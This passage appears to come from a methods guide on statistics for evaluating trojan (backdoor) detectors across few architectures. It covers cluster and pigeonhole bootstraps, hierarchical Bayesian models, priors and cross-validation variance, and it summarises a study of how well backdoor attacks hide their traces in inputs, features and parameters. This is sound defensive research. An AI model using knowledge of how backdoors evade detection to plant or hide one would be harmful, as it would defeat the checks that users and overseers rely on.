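Four architectures allow only 35 distinct redraws if order doesn't matter. Architecture D, the main concern, is missing from 32% of redraws, and no redraw can include an architecture on which the detector does worse than on D. The percentile interval is 0.65 to 0.96, hardly wider than the interval of 0.69 to 0.95 for fixed architectures. If the true AUCs and the noise were normally distributed, this kind of cluster bootstrap interval would contain the true mean only about 81% of the time. The t interval would contain it 95% of the time, which is why it is much wider.

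Saravanan and colleagues say that reducing each group to one number before testing, as the t interval does, loses more statistical power than the hierarchical bootstrap does. For a mean AUC with equal numbers of models in each architecture, much of the bootstrap's apparent advantage arises because it doesn't use the t-distribution's larger multiplier. The hierarchical standard error of 0.105 is larger than the ordinary one, but multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the t interval.

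They also interpret the share of redraws that favour a hypothesis as the probability that the hypothesis is true. This is risky with few groups. In the example, every cluster redraw has a mean AUC above 0.50 because all four observed AUCs are above 0.50. By this reasoning, the detector would certainly be better than chance on average across architectures, but the t-test gives a p-value of just under 5%, which is far from certainty.

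The t interval assumes that AUCs vary roughly normally across architectures, which four values are too few to confirm. AUCs near 1.00 tend to be skewed, because they have far more room to fall than to rise. Economists have the same difficulty with data from a few states or regions. In 2008, Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller reported that standard tests for grouped data reject true hypotheses too often when there are only five to thirty groups, and they proposed bootstrap-t methods that do better.

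One of these methods, the wild cluster bootstrap, randomly flips the signs of whole groups of errors instead of redrawing groups. To test whether the mean AUC differs from 0.50, the analyst would subtract 0.50 from each architecture's AUC and flip the signs of the differences. Four architectures allow 16 combinations of signs. All four observed differences are positive, so only the all-positive and all-negative combinations give a mean as far from zero as the observed one, and the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. Even four perfect AUCs would give the same p-value. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six architectures, and with exactly six, the detector must beat chance on every one.

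The t interval also narrows quickly as architectures are added. Its margin is 2.48 standard deviations of the architecture AUCs with three architectures, 1.59 with four, 1.05 with six and 0.72 with ten. With only three architectures, as in several TrojAI rounds, the interval will often cover most of the range from 0 to 1 unless the AUCs are very similar.

### When every attack meets every architecture

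Many studies use a crossed design, in which each of several attacks is tested on every architecture. The results form a table with, for example, ten attacks as rows and four architectures as columns. Results in the same row tend to be similar because they share an attack, and results in the same column because they share an architecture. Resampling only whole rows or only whole columns therefore misses one source of variation.

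*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples both attacks and architectures. The analyst draws ten attacks and, separately, four architectures, both with replacement, and takes the result for each pairing of a drawn attack with a drawn architecture. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how repeated draws multiply. If one attack is drawn twice and one architecture three times, their shared result appears six times in the resample.

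Suppose each result is the sum of an overall mean, an attack effect, an architecture effect and a remainder. The remainder covers chance and any tendency of an attack to be especially hard to detect on a particular architecture. Write σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E² for the variances of the attack effects, architecture effects and remainders. With *R* attacks and *C* architectures, the true variance of the overall average is

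σ_A²/*R* + σ_B²/*C* + σ_E²/(*RC*)

Owen cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap estimates this variance exactly, even for a complete table with equal variances. In large tables, the pigeonhole bootstrap counts the remainder three times, because the remainder contributes to the variation between rows, between columns and between individual results. If only the remainder varies, the estimated variance is therefore about three times the true variance, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011). With a third factor, such as the data set, it can be about seven times the true variance.

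For that reason, the method has a reputation for being cautious. But in a small table, it also underestimates the effects of the attacks and architectures, just as the cluster bootstrap does. Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.10 for attack effects, 0.14 for architecture effects and 0.15 for the remainder. For a complete table of ten attacks and four architectures, the methods would typically give these standard errors:

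| What the analyst redraws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 40 results individually | 0.034 |
| Attacks only | 0.038 |
| Architectures only | 0.064 |
| Attacks and architectures | 0.077 |
| True standard error | 0.080 |

The pigeonhole bootstrap gives the closest estimate, but it is still slightly too small because the four architectures account for most of the variance. An analyst with a complete table can avoid resampling by adding the variance of the row averages divided by *R* to the variance of the column averages divided by *C*, then subtracting the estimated remainder variance divided by *RC*. The result is correct on average, but it gives only a standard error, and the interval still needs a larger multiplier when there are few architectures.

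Sellam and colleagues apply the same idea to models and test examples. Their multi-bootstrap redraws training seeds and examples separately, then averages the performance of the drawn models on the drawn examples. It would suit an input-level detector such as *LoRAScan*, whose tests appear to have used the same prompts on every base model. Redrawing both adapters and prompts would account for the variation from each. With thousands of prompts, the remainder contributes so little to the variance that counting it three times would hardly matter. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for metrics that are averages over test examples, such as accuracy, and conjecture that it also works for AUC.

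### Ten attacks or 76 configurations

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well backdoors hide, shows how redrawing whole groups can affect published conclusions. The study compared ten attacks using three kinds of measure. Input measures record how much the trigger changes an image, feature measures record how clearly triggered and clean images separate inside the network, and parameter measures record whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few parts of the network. Nine attacks had eight configurations each, from four data sets and two poisoning rates, and one attack had four, for a total of 76.

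Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the measures to see whether they agreed on which configurations left the largest traces. At first they treated the 76 configurations as independent. But configurations of the same attack share a trigger and an implementation, so they also ran a cluster bootstrap that drew ten whole attacks 2,000 times:

| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval from redrawing attacks |
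|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The intervals for parameter with parameter and for input with parameter include zero. Tajalli and colleagues report that redrawing the configurations independently would have made both intervals exclude zero. The input with parameter result matters more, because one of the study's main themes is that attacks with faint triggers appear to leave larger traces in the parameters. This tendency may be real, but ten attacks are too few to establish it.

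The central finding, that measures of the same kind agree more than measures of different kinds, still held, with an average gap of 0.50 and an interval of 0.28 to 0.62. Some measures are calculated from others, which inflates the agreement. Removing three of these reduced the gap to 0.35, but its interval of 0.09 to 0.52 still excluded zero. A cluster bootstrap with ten groups tends to give slightly narrow intervals, which matters more for the second interval because its lower end is closer to zero.

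Tajalli and colleagues also found that pooling lowered the average correlation between parameter measures. It was +0.27 over all configurations but +0.50 when they calculated it within each data set and averaged the results. The measures have very different scales on different data sets, so pooling hid some of their agreement. Similarly, pooling can lower an AUC when detection scores differ between architectures.

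Each configuration had been trained only once, so four attacks were retrained with four more seeds to measure the variation. The two basic parameter measures typically varied by about 17% from seed to seed. The success rate of one attack, WaNet, ranged from 64% to nearly 100%. The cluster bootstrap already accounts for this noise, because the noise contributes to the differences between the observed attacks. But each resampled attack kept its results on the same four image data sets, so the intervals do not show how much the correlations might change on other data sets.

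## What can a hierarchical model add?

A bootstrap puts a margin of error on a detector's average performance, but some users need the best estimate for a single architecture, such as D, or a range for a fifth architecture that nobody has tested. A hierarchical model treats each architecture's true performance as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the individual values. It can then predict a range for a new architecture. It also pulls each tested architecture's estimate towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling.

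### Partial pooling in the four-architecture example

The simplest hierarchical model has two levels. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes it for combining medical studies. For architectures, the lower level is a normal distribution for each observed AUC, centred on the architecture's true AUC, with a sampling variance *s*² that reflects how few models were tested. The upper level is a normal distribution for the true AUCs, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, so the between-architecture variance is τ².

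The four observed AUCs have a variance of 0.0368, of which sampling noise accounts for 0.0169 on average. Subtracting leaves a between-architecture variance of about 0.020, so τ is about 0.14. The share of the observed variance that reflects real differences is the weight

*w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²) = 0.0199/0.0368 = 0.54

and each architecture keeps that share of its distance from the mean:

pooled estimate = 0.82 + 0.54 × (observed AUC − 0.82)

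| Architecture | Observed AUC | Partially pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Pooling moves the extreme results most because the best of several noisy results is usually due partly to good luck and the worst partly to bad luck. If τ were 0.14, pooling would reduce the typical error of an architecture's estimate, averaged over architectures, from 0.13 to about 0.105. But if the detector truly is close to useless on D, pooling makes D's estimate worse.

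The calculation gave all four architectures the same weight. The more general formula in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) uses each study's own sampling variance, so small studies move further towards the mean than large ones. This works badly for architecture A, whose estimated variance is zero because its AUC is 1.00. Its weight is therefore 1, and it does not move. The overall mean also gives more weight to precise results, so A's spurious precision raises it from 0.82 to 0.88. Architecture D, which has the largest estimated variance, then moves from 0.56 to 0.77.

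Every architecture in the example has five clean and five trojaned models, so there is no good reason to treat A's result as more precise. One fix is to average the four variances. Another is to calculate the sampling variance once, at the mean AUC of 0.82, which gives 0.020 and lowers the weight to 0.45. A's estimate then moves to 0.90 and D's to 0.70.

### A model for counts of flagged models

Higgins and colleagues advise analysts who have the raw counts to use binomial probabilities instead of an estimate and its standard error. This also removes the difficulty with perfect results, because a detector with a true rate of *p* catches five out of five with probability *p*⁵, which is a sensible quantity for any *p*. For the trojaned models, the hierarchical model has four parts:

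1. The number of trojaned models caught in architecture *j* is binomial, with *n*ⱼ models and a true detection rate of *p*ⱼ.
2. The log-odds of that rate, ln(*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)), equal μ + τ*z*ⱼ. Log-odds can take any value, so the rates always stay between 0 and 1.
3. Each *z*ⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It records how far architecture *j* lies from the average.
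4. The average μ and the spread τ each get a prior, which is a probability distribution that states what values are plausible before the test.

A normal prior for μ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 allows typical detection rates from about 5% to 95%. The prior for τ matters far more. The analyst estimates false-positive rates with a second copy of the hierarchical model, built for the clean models. This copy needs its own μ and τ because a detector may have a similar false-positive rate across architectures but catch trojans much more easily in some than in others.

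Software then draws thousands of sets of parameter values, with probability proportional to how well each set fits both the data and the priors. These draws represent the posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the drawn values for any quantity form its 95% credible interval. To predict the detection rate on a new architecture, the analyst takes each draw's μ and τ, picks a new *z* at random and converts the resulting log-odds to a rate.

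Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the detector catches 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the five trojaned models in architectures A to D. These rates have a variance of 0.027. If the true rate were 80% everywhere, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.032 on average. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives a negative estimate of the between-architecture variance. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero, which would make the pooled estimate 80% for every architecture. These counts can come from the same scores that produced AUCs from 0.56 to 1.00, so the apparent lack of differences comes partly from reducing each score to a yes or no. The posterior distribution does not fix τ at zero, because it includes every value of τ that fits the counts reasonably well.

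Medical researchers use similar models to combine studies of a diagnostic test. In 2005, Johannes Reitsma and colleagues proposed one that gives the log-odds of sensitivity and specificity (the true-positive and true-negative rates) a joint normal distribution across studies. It includes a correlation between the two because studies with lower thresholds tend to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. In 2001, Carolyn Rutter and Constantine Gatsonis had published a model that describes each study by a threshold and an accuracy. Either model would suit a detector whose scores run higher on some architectures than on others. But four architectures are too few to estimate the correlation well. If the observed correlation across the four is zero, its 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 0.96.

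### A model for detection scores

A second hierarchical model uses the scores themselves and calculates AUC from them. Each architecture *j* has a baseline *a*ⱼ, the average score of its clean models, and a separation *d*ⱼ, the amount by which its trojaned models score higher on average:

clean score = *a*ⱼ + normal noise with standard deviation σ₀

trojaned score = *a*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ + normal noise with standard deviation σ₁

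The baselines vary across architectures around a mean α with standard deviation τₐ, and the separations vary around a mean δ with standard deviation τ_d. If the analyst first rescales the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, normal priors with standard deviation 1 are reasonable for α and δ. The model's four standard deviations need priors that allow only positive values, such as a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero).

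The difference between a random trojaned score and a random clean score in architecture *j* is normal with mean *d*ⱼ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUCⱼ = Φ(*d*ⱼ/√(σ₀² + σ₁²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In architecture C, the clean scores average 0.36 and the trojaned scores 0.63, so *d* is 0.27. The two variances add up to 0.109, and the AUC is Φ(0.27/0.33) = 0.79, close to the observed 0.80.

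An observed AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while this model also uses the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the clean models of architecture A average 0.20 and its trojaned models 0.80, with the same spread as in C. All 25 pairs might well be in the right order, giving an observed AUC of 1.00, but the formula gives Φ(0.60/0.33) = 0.97. The model also estimates σ₀ and σ₁ from all four architectures together, which gives 16 degrees of freedom for each instead of the 4 from a single architecture.

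The same parameters can be used to estimate how well the detector would perform if users applied one threshold to every architecture. A trojaned model of one architecture and a clean model of another also differ in their baselines, which adds 2τₐ² to the variance of the difference between their scores. If every architecture had C's separation and τₐ were 0.20, the AUC would be 0.79 within architectures but 0.73 across them. A model fitted only to the four AUCs could not be used to estimate the AUC across architectures.

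A hierarchical model requires stronger assumptions. As with the parametric bootstrap, the result depends on the spacing of the scores and can miss a rare kind of trojan that evades the detector. Sharing σ₀ and σ₁ across architectures is also a mistake if scores are much noisier for some of them. The analyst should at least simulate new scores from the fitted model and check that they resemble the real ones.

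### Predicting performance on a fifth architecture

Four architectures provide very little information about how much architectures differ. Under a normal distribution, the variance of four observations has only three degrees of freedom. For the observed standard deviation of 0.192, the 95% range for the true one is

√(3 × 0.0368/9.35) to √(3 × 0.0368/0.216), or 0.11 to 0.72

where 9.35 and 0.216 are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution. This range is for the total standard deviation, sampling noise included. Its upper end is impossible, since numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Its lower end is below 0.13, the amount that sampling noise would produce by itself, so the four true AUCs might even be equal.

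Higgins and colleagues propose a prediction interval that allows for both the variation between groups and the uncertainty of the mean. With *k* groups, it is

μ̂ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean and *t* comes from the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. For the example, this gives

0.82 ± 4.30 × √(0.0199 + 0.0092) = 0.82 ± 0.73

After truncation at 1, the interval runs from 0.09 to 1.00. It includes 0.50, so the test can't rule out that the detector is no better than chance on a fifth architecture. More models of the same four architectures would reduce the sampling noise but leave the multiplier at 4.30. With ten architectures, the multiplier would be 2.31.

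A prediction interval can change the practical conclusion even with more groups. Higgins and colleagues combined 14 studies of whether people with eating disorders have more difficulty switching between tasks. The average effect was clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.53, but the prediction interval for the effect in a new study included zero, running from −0.01 to 0.74. Their Bayesian analysis allowed more fully for uncertainty about τ and gave a wider prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84.

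The simple formula treats a single estimate of τ as the known value. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, criticise it for relying on a large-sample approximation, which is a weakness when there are few studies. The formula can also produce limits outside the possible range, like the upper limit of 1.55 in the example before truncation. Röver and colleagues suggest transforming the scale if τ is not well below a quarter of the range, or 0.25 for AUC. The estimate of 0.14 is close enough to that to be a concern.

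The score model needs no truncation, because its formula always gives an AUC between 0 and 1. Suppose the ratio *d*ⱼ/√(σ₀² + σ₁²) has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 across architectures. An architecture with the mean ratio then has an AUC of 0.84, and 95% of architectures have AUCs between 0.43 and 0.99. The interval extends much further below 0.84 than above it, as it should when the average is high.

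### How the prior on τ drives the answer

The prior on τ would hardly matter with dozens of architectures, but with four it can determine the conclusion, because a wide range of values fit the data about equally well. In the example, the best-fitting τ is 0.14, but the observed AUCs would be 55% as probable if τ were zero.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends starting with a uniform prior on τ, which treats all values as equally plausible. This prior worked well on data from eight schools that tested coaching programmes for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. When he kept only the first three schools, the posterior included unrealistically large values of τ. He expects such overestimates with fewer than about five groups. With one or two groups, an unbounded uniform prior gives no usable posterior.

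For the three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls slowly, so huge values are unlikely but still possible. He set its scale at 25 test points, a little above the differences he expected. Polson and Scott later argued for the half-Cauchy as a general default in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012). Röver and colleagues focus on half-normal priors, which fall more quickly. In their experience, the choice between similar shapes matters less than the range of τ that gets most of the probability.

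Gelman advises against the once-common inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. This prior was meant to be uninformative, but the result depends on which small number the analyst picks, because the prior has a sharp peak close to zero and the data can never rule out a τ of zero. A later simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), found that half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the between-group standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors in most settings.

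To check how much the prior matters, the analyst can refit the model with a series of priors, each allowing larger differences than the one before. Röver and colleagues note that the posteriors will then follow the same order, which makes the comparison easy to read. This table does so for the simple AUC model, with a sampling variance of 0.0169 for every architecture and a flat prior on the mean:

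| Prior on τ | Prior median | Posterior median | A | D | Lower limit of 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Under the three half-normal priors, the posterior median of τ is almost the same as the prior median. With the same 40 models, an analyst who assumes small differences between architectures will conclude that the detector should beat chance on a fifth architecture, while one who allows for larger differences will not. The estimates for A are less sensitive to the prior than those for D, mainly because A is closer to the mean.

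The check can be trusted only if the analyst chooses the main prior before seeing the results. The analyst should justify that prior so readers can judge it, and should also report the prediction under at least one wider prior. Röver and colleagues also point out that credible intervals have the stated coverage only on average over the prior. If architectures differ more than the prior made likely, the intervals will miss the true value more often than stated.

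For the count model, priors on the log-odds scale are hard to judge until the analyst translates them into rates. Röver and colleagues tabulate how far half-normal priors allow the odds in one group to differ from the average. Applied to a detector with a typical detection rate of 80%, their figures imply:

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Odds relative to the average (95% range) | Detection rates across architectures |
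|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 to 1.24 | 76% to 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 to 1.55 | 72% to 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 to 2.98 | 58% to 92% |
| 1.0 | 0.11 to 8.89 | 31% to 97% |

Earlier tests can help in choosing the prior's scale. For one team's detectors in TrojAI's September 2022 round, the gap in accuracy between ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 models was 2.2 in log-odds. A prior with a scale of 0.1 would make a gap that large almost impossible. This is one team in one round, but it suggests that a scale of about 1 is more realistic for detectors. Röver and colleagues cite a classification of medical studies in which a τ above 1 is "fairly extreme", so a prior borrowed from medicine might be too narrow.

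### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted this approach for testing language models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for hierarchical Bayesian models, which they recommend especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their first example has the same structure as the count model above, but correct answers from a language model replace flagged models, and two domains, coding and reasoning, replace architectures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the overall estimate fell midway between the two. Pooling the questions would have given about 78%, because there were far more reasoning questions.

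Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains. The two domains were 1.8 apart in log-odds, so each was about nine times the prior's scale from their midpoint. With thousands of questions per domain, the data outweighed the prior and the estimates stayed close to the raw accuracies. Five models per architecture would be too few to outweigh it. At a detection rate of 80%, the log-odds for five models have a sampling variance of about 1.25. If τ is 0.1, the weight on an architecture's own result is 0.01/1.26, or less than 1%, and the estimated rates will be nearly identical for all architectures, however the detector performed on each.

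The framework's low-data example also has more data than a typical detector test. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task for each language model and setting. But there were 165 tasks and 11,650 attempts in total, so the software could use many groups to estimate how much tasks differ. A detector test on four architectures has only four groups, with few models in each.

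In that example, the language models tended to pass or fail a given task on every attempt, and a statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted better than an ordinary binomial one. A detector may similarly catch every trojan in some architectures and none in others. The normal distribution of log-odds would then describe detection rates poorly, and few real architectures would be near its average.

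Luettgau and colleagues also propose declaring two results equivalent when the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe in small tests. A detector that catches 4 of 5 trojans has a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%, and one that catches 80 of 100 has an interval of 71% to 87%. The second interval lies inside the first only because five models are too few to give a narrow interval. Credible intervals with weak priors would behave in much the same way.

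A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested hierarchical models against the cluster bootstrap and two methods that ignore grouping. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's. Stability is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a method than accuracy, because a prior strong enough to override the data would produce stable estimates even if they were wrong.

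*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package, evalstats, that does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 data points. A hierarchical model always returns an answer, even for two trained models, so the analyst has to find out how much of that answer came from the prior.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) compares the bootstrap with a different hierarchical model. This model draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution, rather than drawing its log-odds from a normal distribution. The beta distribution's two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures. In the paper's demonstration, models A and B are tested on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both score exactly 50% on every task, except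 that B gets 115 of the 200 questions (57.5%) right on the first. B's true advantage is 2.5 percentage points on that task and zero on the others.

The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's was −5.9 to 1.0 percentage points, which includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval was −2.1 to −0.3 points, which Longjohn and colleagues count as correctly showing that B is better. However, their priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 earlier answers for each model, centred on an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If B had scored 100 out of 200, the same as A, these priors would still have put B ahead by about 1.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The demonstration shows that correct prior knowledge helps, but a tester who assumed in advance that a detector was good could conclude that it was good even from uninformative data.

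The paper's analysis of a real image benchmark used much weaker priors. In detector tests, every detector and architecture should have the same prior unless there is independent evidence for a difference. The *HiBayES* software is designed for logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework, but general statistical packages such as PyMC and NumPyro can fit all the models described here.

### When architectures are not exchangeable

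Partial pooling assumes that the architectures are exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues define this as a judgement that the groups' true values may differ but that nobody could say in advance which would be higher. Exchangeability does not require random sampling of the groups, which partly answers the complaint that testers pick popular architectures. But a tester often knows something in advance. The designers of a detector developed on convolutional networks would expect it to do worse on transformers, and it makes little sense to pull a transformer's result towards the average of three convolutional networks.

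One reply is to include the known difference as a covariate, so that the model pools only the variation the covariate doesn't explain. Suppose A, B and C are convolutional networks and D is a transformer. The AUCs of the first three have a mean of 0.91 and a variance of 0.0101, slightly below their average sampling variance of 0.0105. The estimated variance between them is therefore zero, and all three estimates move to 0.91. D is the only transformer, so its estimate stays at the raw result of 0.56, whereas without the covariate it was 0.68. The covariate therefore makes the detector's weakness look like a property of transformers in general, although the evidence comes from only one architecture.

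An analyst who picks the covariate after seeing the results can explain away almost any outlier this way. The analyst should therefore choose the groups based on what was known before the test, and each group needs several architectures. In this example, D would be the only direct evidence about a new transformer, and no statistical model can estimate how much transformers differ from one another using only one.

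The other option is to report each architecture separately. A company that uses only architecture D can then read D's own AUC of 0.56, with its Newcombe interval of 0.24 to 0.83, without assuming anything about the other three. The interval is wide, but it comes from the kind of model the company will use. A paper that reports partially pooled estimates should give the raw result for each architecture beside them, because a pooled value of 0.68 could otherwise hide that the detector hardly beat chance on the ten models tested.

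## What if the detector itself was trained or calibrated on few models?

Developers build some trojan detectors using other trained models. They may fit a classifier to models labelled clean or trojaned, or use a few clean models to set the score above which a model counts as suspicious. A different set of models would have produced a different detector, and an interval calculated only from the test models does not account for this variation.

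### The finished detector and the method that built it

A company that has bought a detector wants to know how well that detector works. A researcher who proposes a method for building detectors wants to know how well the method works on average, since other people will apply it to their own models. Both might report the same AUC from the same test, but the researcher needs a wider margin of error.

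Suppose the choice of test models gives the AUC a standard error of 0.05, and the true AUCs of detectors each built from a fresh training set of the same size have a standard deviation of 0.06. The company's standard error is then 0.05, and the researcher's is √(0.05² + 0.06²) = 0.078. Extra test models reduce only the 0.05. To reduce the 0.06, the researcher has to build several detectors from separate training sets and average their results. Retraining with new seeds, as Shire and Kim did, captures variation from the training process but not from the choice of training data.

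The average also depends on the size of the training set. In TrojAI's Round 9, Huster and colleagues had only about 23 training models for each of their nine classifiers, and many did poorly. After NIST released the test models, the team roughly quadrupled the training set by adding them. All nine classifiers then had AUCs of at least 0.6 on the holdout models, averaging 0.77. The team concludes that their method generally needs about 50 training models, although some architectures need far fewer.

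### How one team tuned and tested its detector

Huster and colleagues' detector is a logistic regression on 1,000 of a network's weights. Apart from Round 9, they concentrated on active TrojAI rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. For each version of the detector, they tuned one setting, *P*, which controls how strongly the regression penalises large coefficients. For each candidate value between 0.0001 and 10,000, they held out a random 10% of the training models, trained on the rest and calculated the cross-entropy on the held-out models. They did this 30 times, chose the value with the lowest cross-entropy and retrained the classifier on all the training models. NIST then tested the detector on its sequestered models.

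With 40 training models, each hold-out contains only four. Over 30 hold-outs, a model is tested three times on average but has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of never being tested. Ten-fold cross-validation tests every model once by dividing the models into ten groups (folds) and holding out each in turn.

For the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, only the 250 training models for each task had public labels, so Huster and colleagues had no separate test set. They held out 10% of the models in repeated trials and averaged the AUCs. The version of their detector that sorts the weights averaged 0.87 on the digit-recognition networks, 0.90 on the traffic-sign networks and 1.00 on the other two tasks. They fixed *P* at 3, a value that had worked well in other experiments. If they had picked the value with the best held-out AUC and reported that AUC, the result would have been too optimistic.

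### What the spread over repeated hold-outs measures

Dividing the standard deviation of the held-out AUCs by the square root of the number of hold-outs gives a standard error that approaches zero as hold-outs are added, even if nobody trains another model. The hold-outs all draw on the same models, and two training sets that each contain a random 90% of those models share about 90% of their members. The spread of the AUCs therefore mainly reflects the small size of each held-out set, and is a poor guide to how the detector would change if it were trained on entirely new models.

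Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction. If the results of any two hold-outs have correlation ρ and each result has variance σ², the average of *J* results has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*)

and the part that contains only ρ never shrinks. The true correlation is hard to estimate, so they substitute the share of the data held out. With *n*₁ training models, *n*₂ held-out models and a standard deviation of *s* among the results, this gives

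standard error = *s* √(1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁)

For the digit-recognition networks, each hold-out contained 25 models. At an AUC of 0.87, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.075 for a test of that size. If *s* is 0.075, the two calculations give:

| Number of hold-outs | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
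| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

The correction stops the margin from vanishing, but it hardly accounts for the choice of training models. A fixed detector tested once on all 250 models would have a standard error of 0.023, almost the same as the corrected figure for 1,000 hold-outs. This is because Nadeau and Bengio derived ρ by assuming that the loss on a test case depends on the size of the training set but not on which examples are in it. That assumption is least plausible when the training set is small. They also derived the formula for average losses, so using it for AUC is an approximation.

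The correction is still much better than none. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition data set and ran tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test rejected it about 10% of the time or slightly less. Using more than 15 hold-outs added little statistical power.

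### Why cross-validation has no simple margin of error

Cross-validation tests each model exactly once, which might suggest that the results are independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed why they are not. Two models in the same fold face a detector trained on the same data, so their errors have a covariance ω. Two models in different folds face detectors whose training sets overlap, and each model helped to train the detector that the other one faces. Their errors have a covariance γ. For *n* models in folds of *m*, the variance of the average error is

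σ²/*n* + ω(*m* − 1)/*n* + γ(*n* − *m*)/*n*

where σ² is the variance of a single error. Take 40 models in ten folds of four, with σ² at 0.16 and both covariances at 0.003. The standard error is 0.083, but the usual formula, which ignores the covariances, gives 0.063. A covariance of less than 2% of σ² is enough to cause this because it applies to every pair of models.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation result, calculated from a single run, is unbiased for every distribution of the data. An unlucky choice of data can raise the errors in all the folds together without changing how much they differ from one another. Bengio and Grandvalet add that repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because the new folds contain the same data.

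Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, tested the usual interval on a simulated logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. A detector that learns from 1,000 weights in each of 90 networks is a similar case, although its features would have been selected beforehand, unlike the simulated ones.

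They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of the method better than the error of the finished model. Once the input features are fixed, the cross-validation result is statistically independent of the finished model's true error, so a good result doesn't indicate that this model is better than others built the same way. The proof does not cover trojan detectors, but it gives the company in the earlier example a reason to test its own detector on separate models.

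Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation to get better intervals. The analyst holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the rest and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The analyst repeats this over many random splits, averages the squared differences and subtracts the noise due to the small held-out folds. The result estimates how far cross-validation tends to be from the finished model's error. In many of their simulations, the resulting intervals had about the right coverage.

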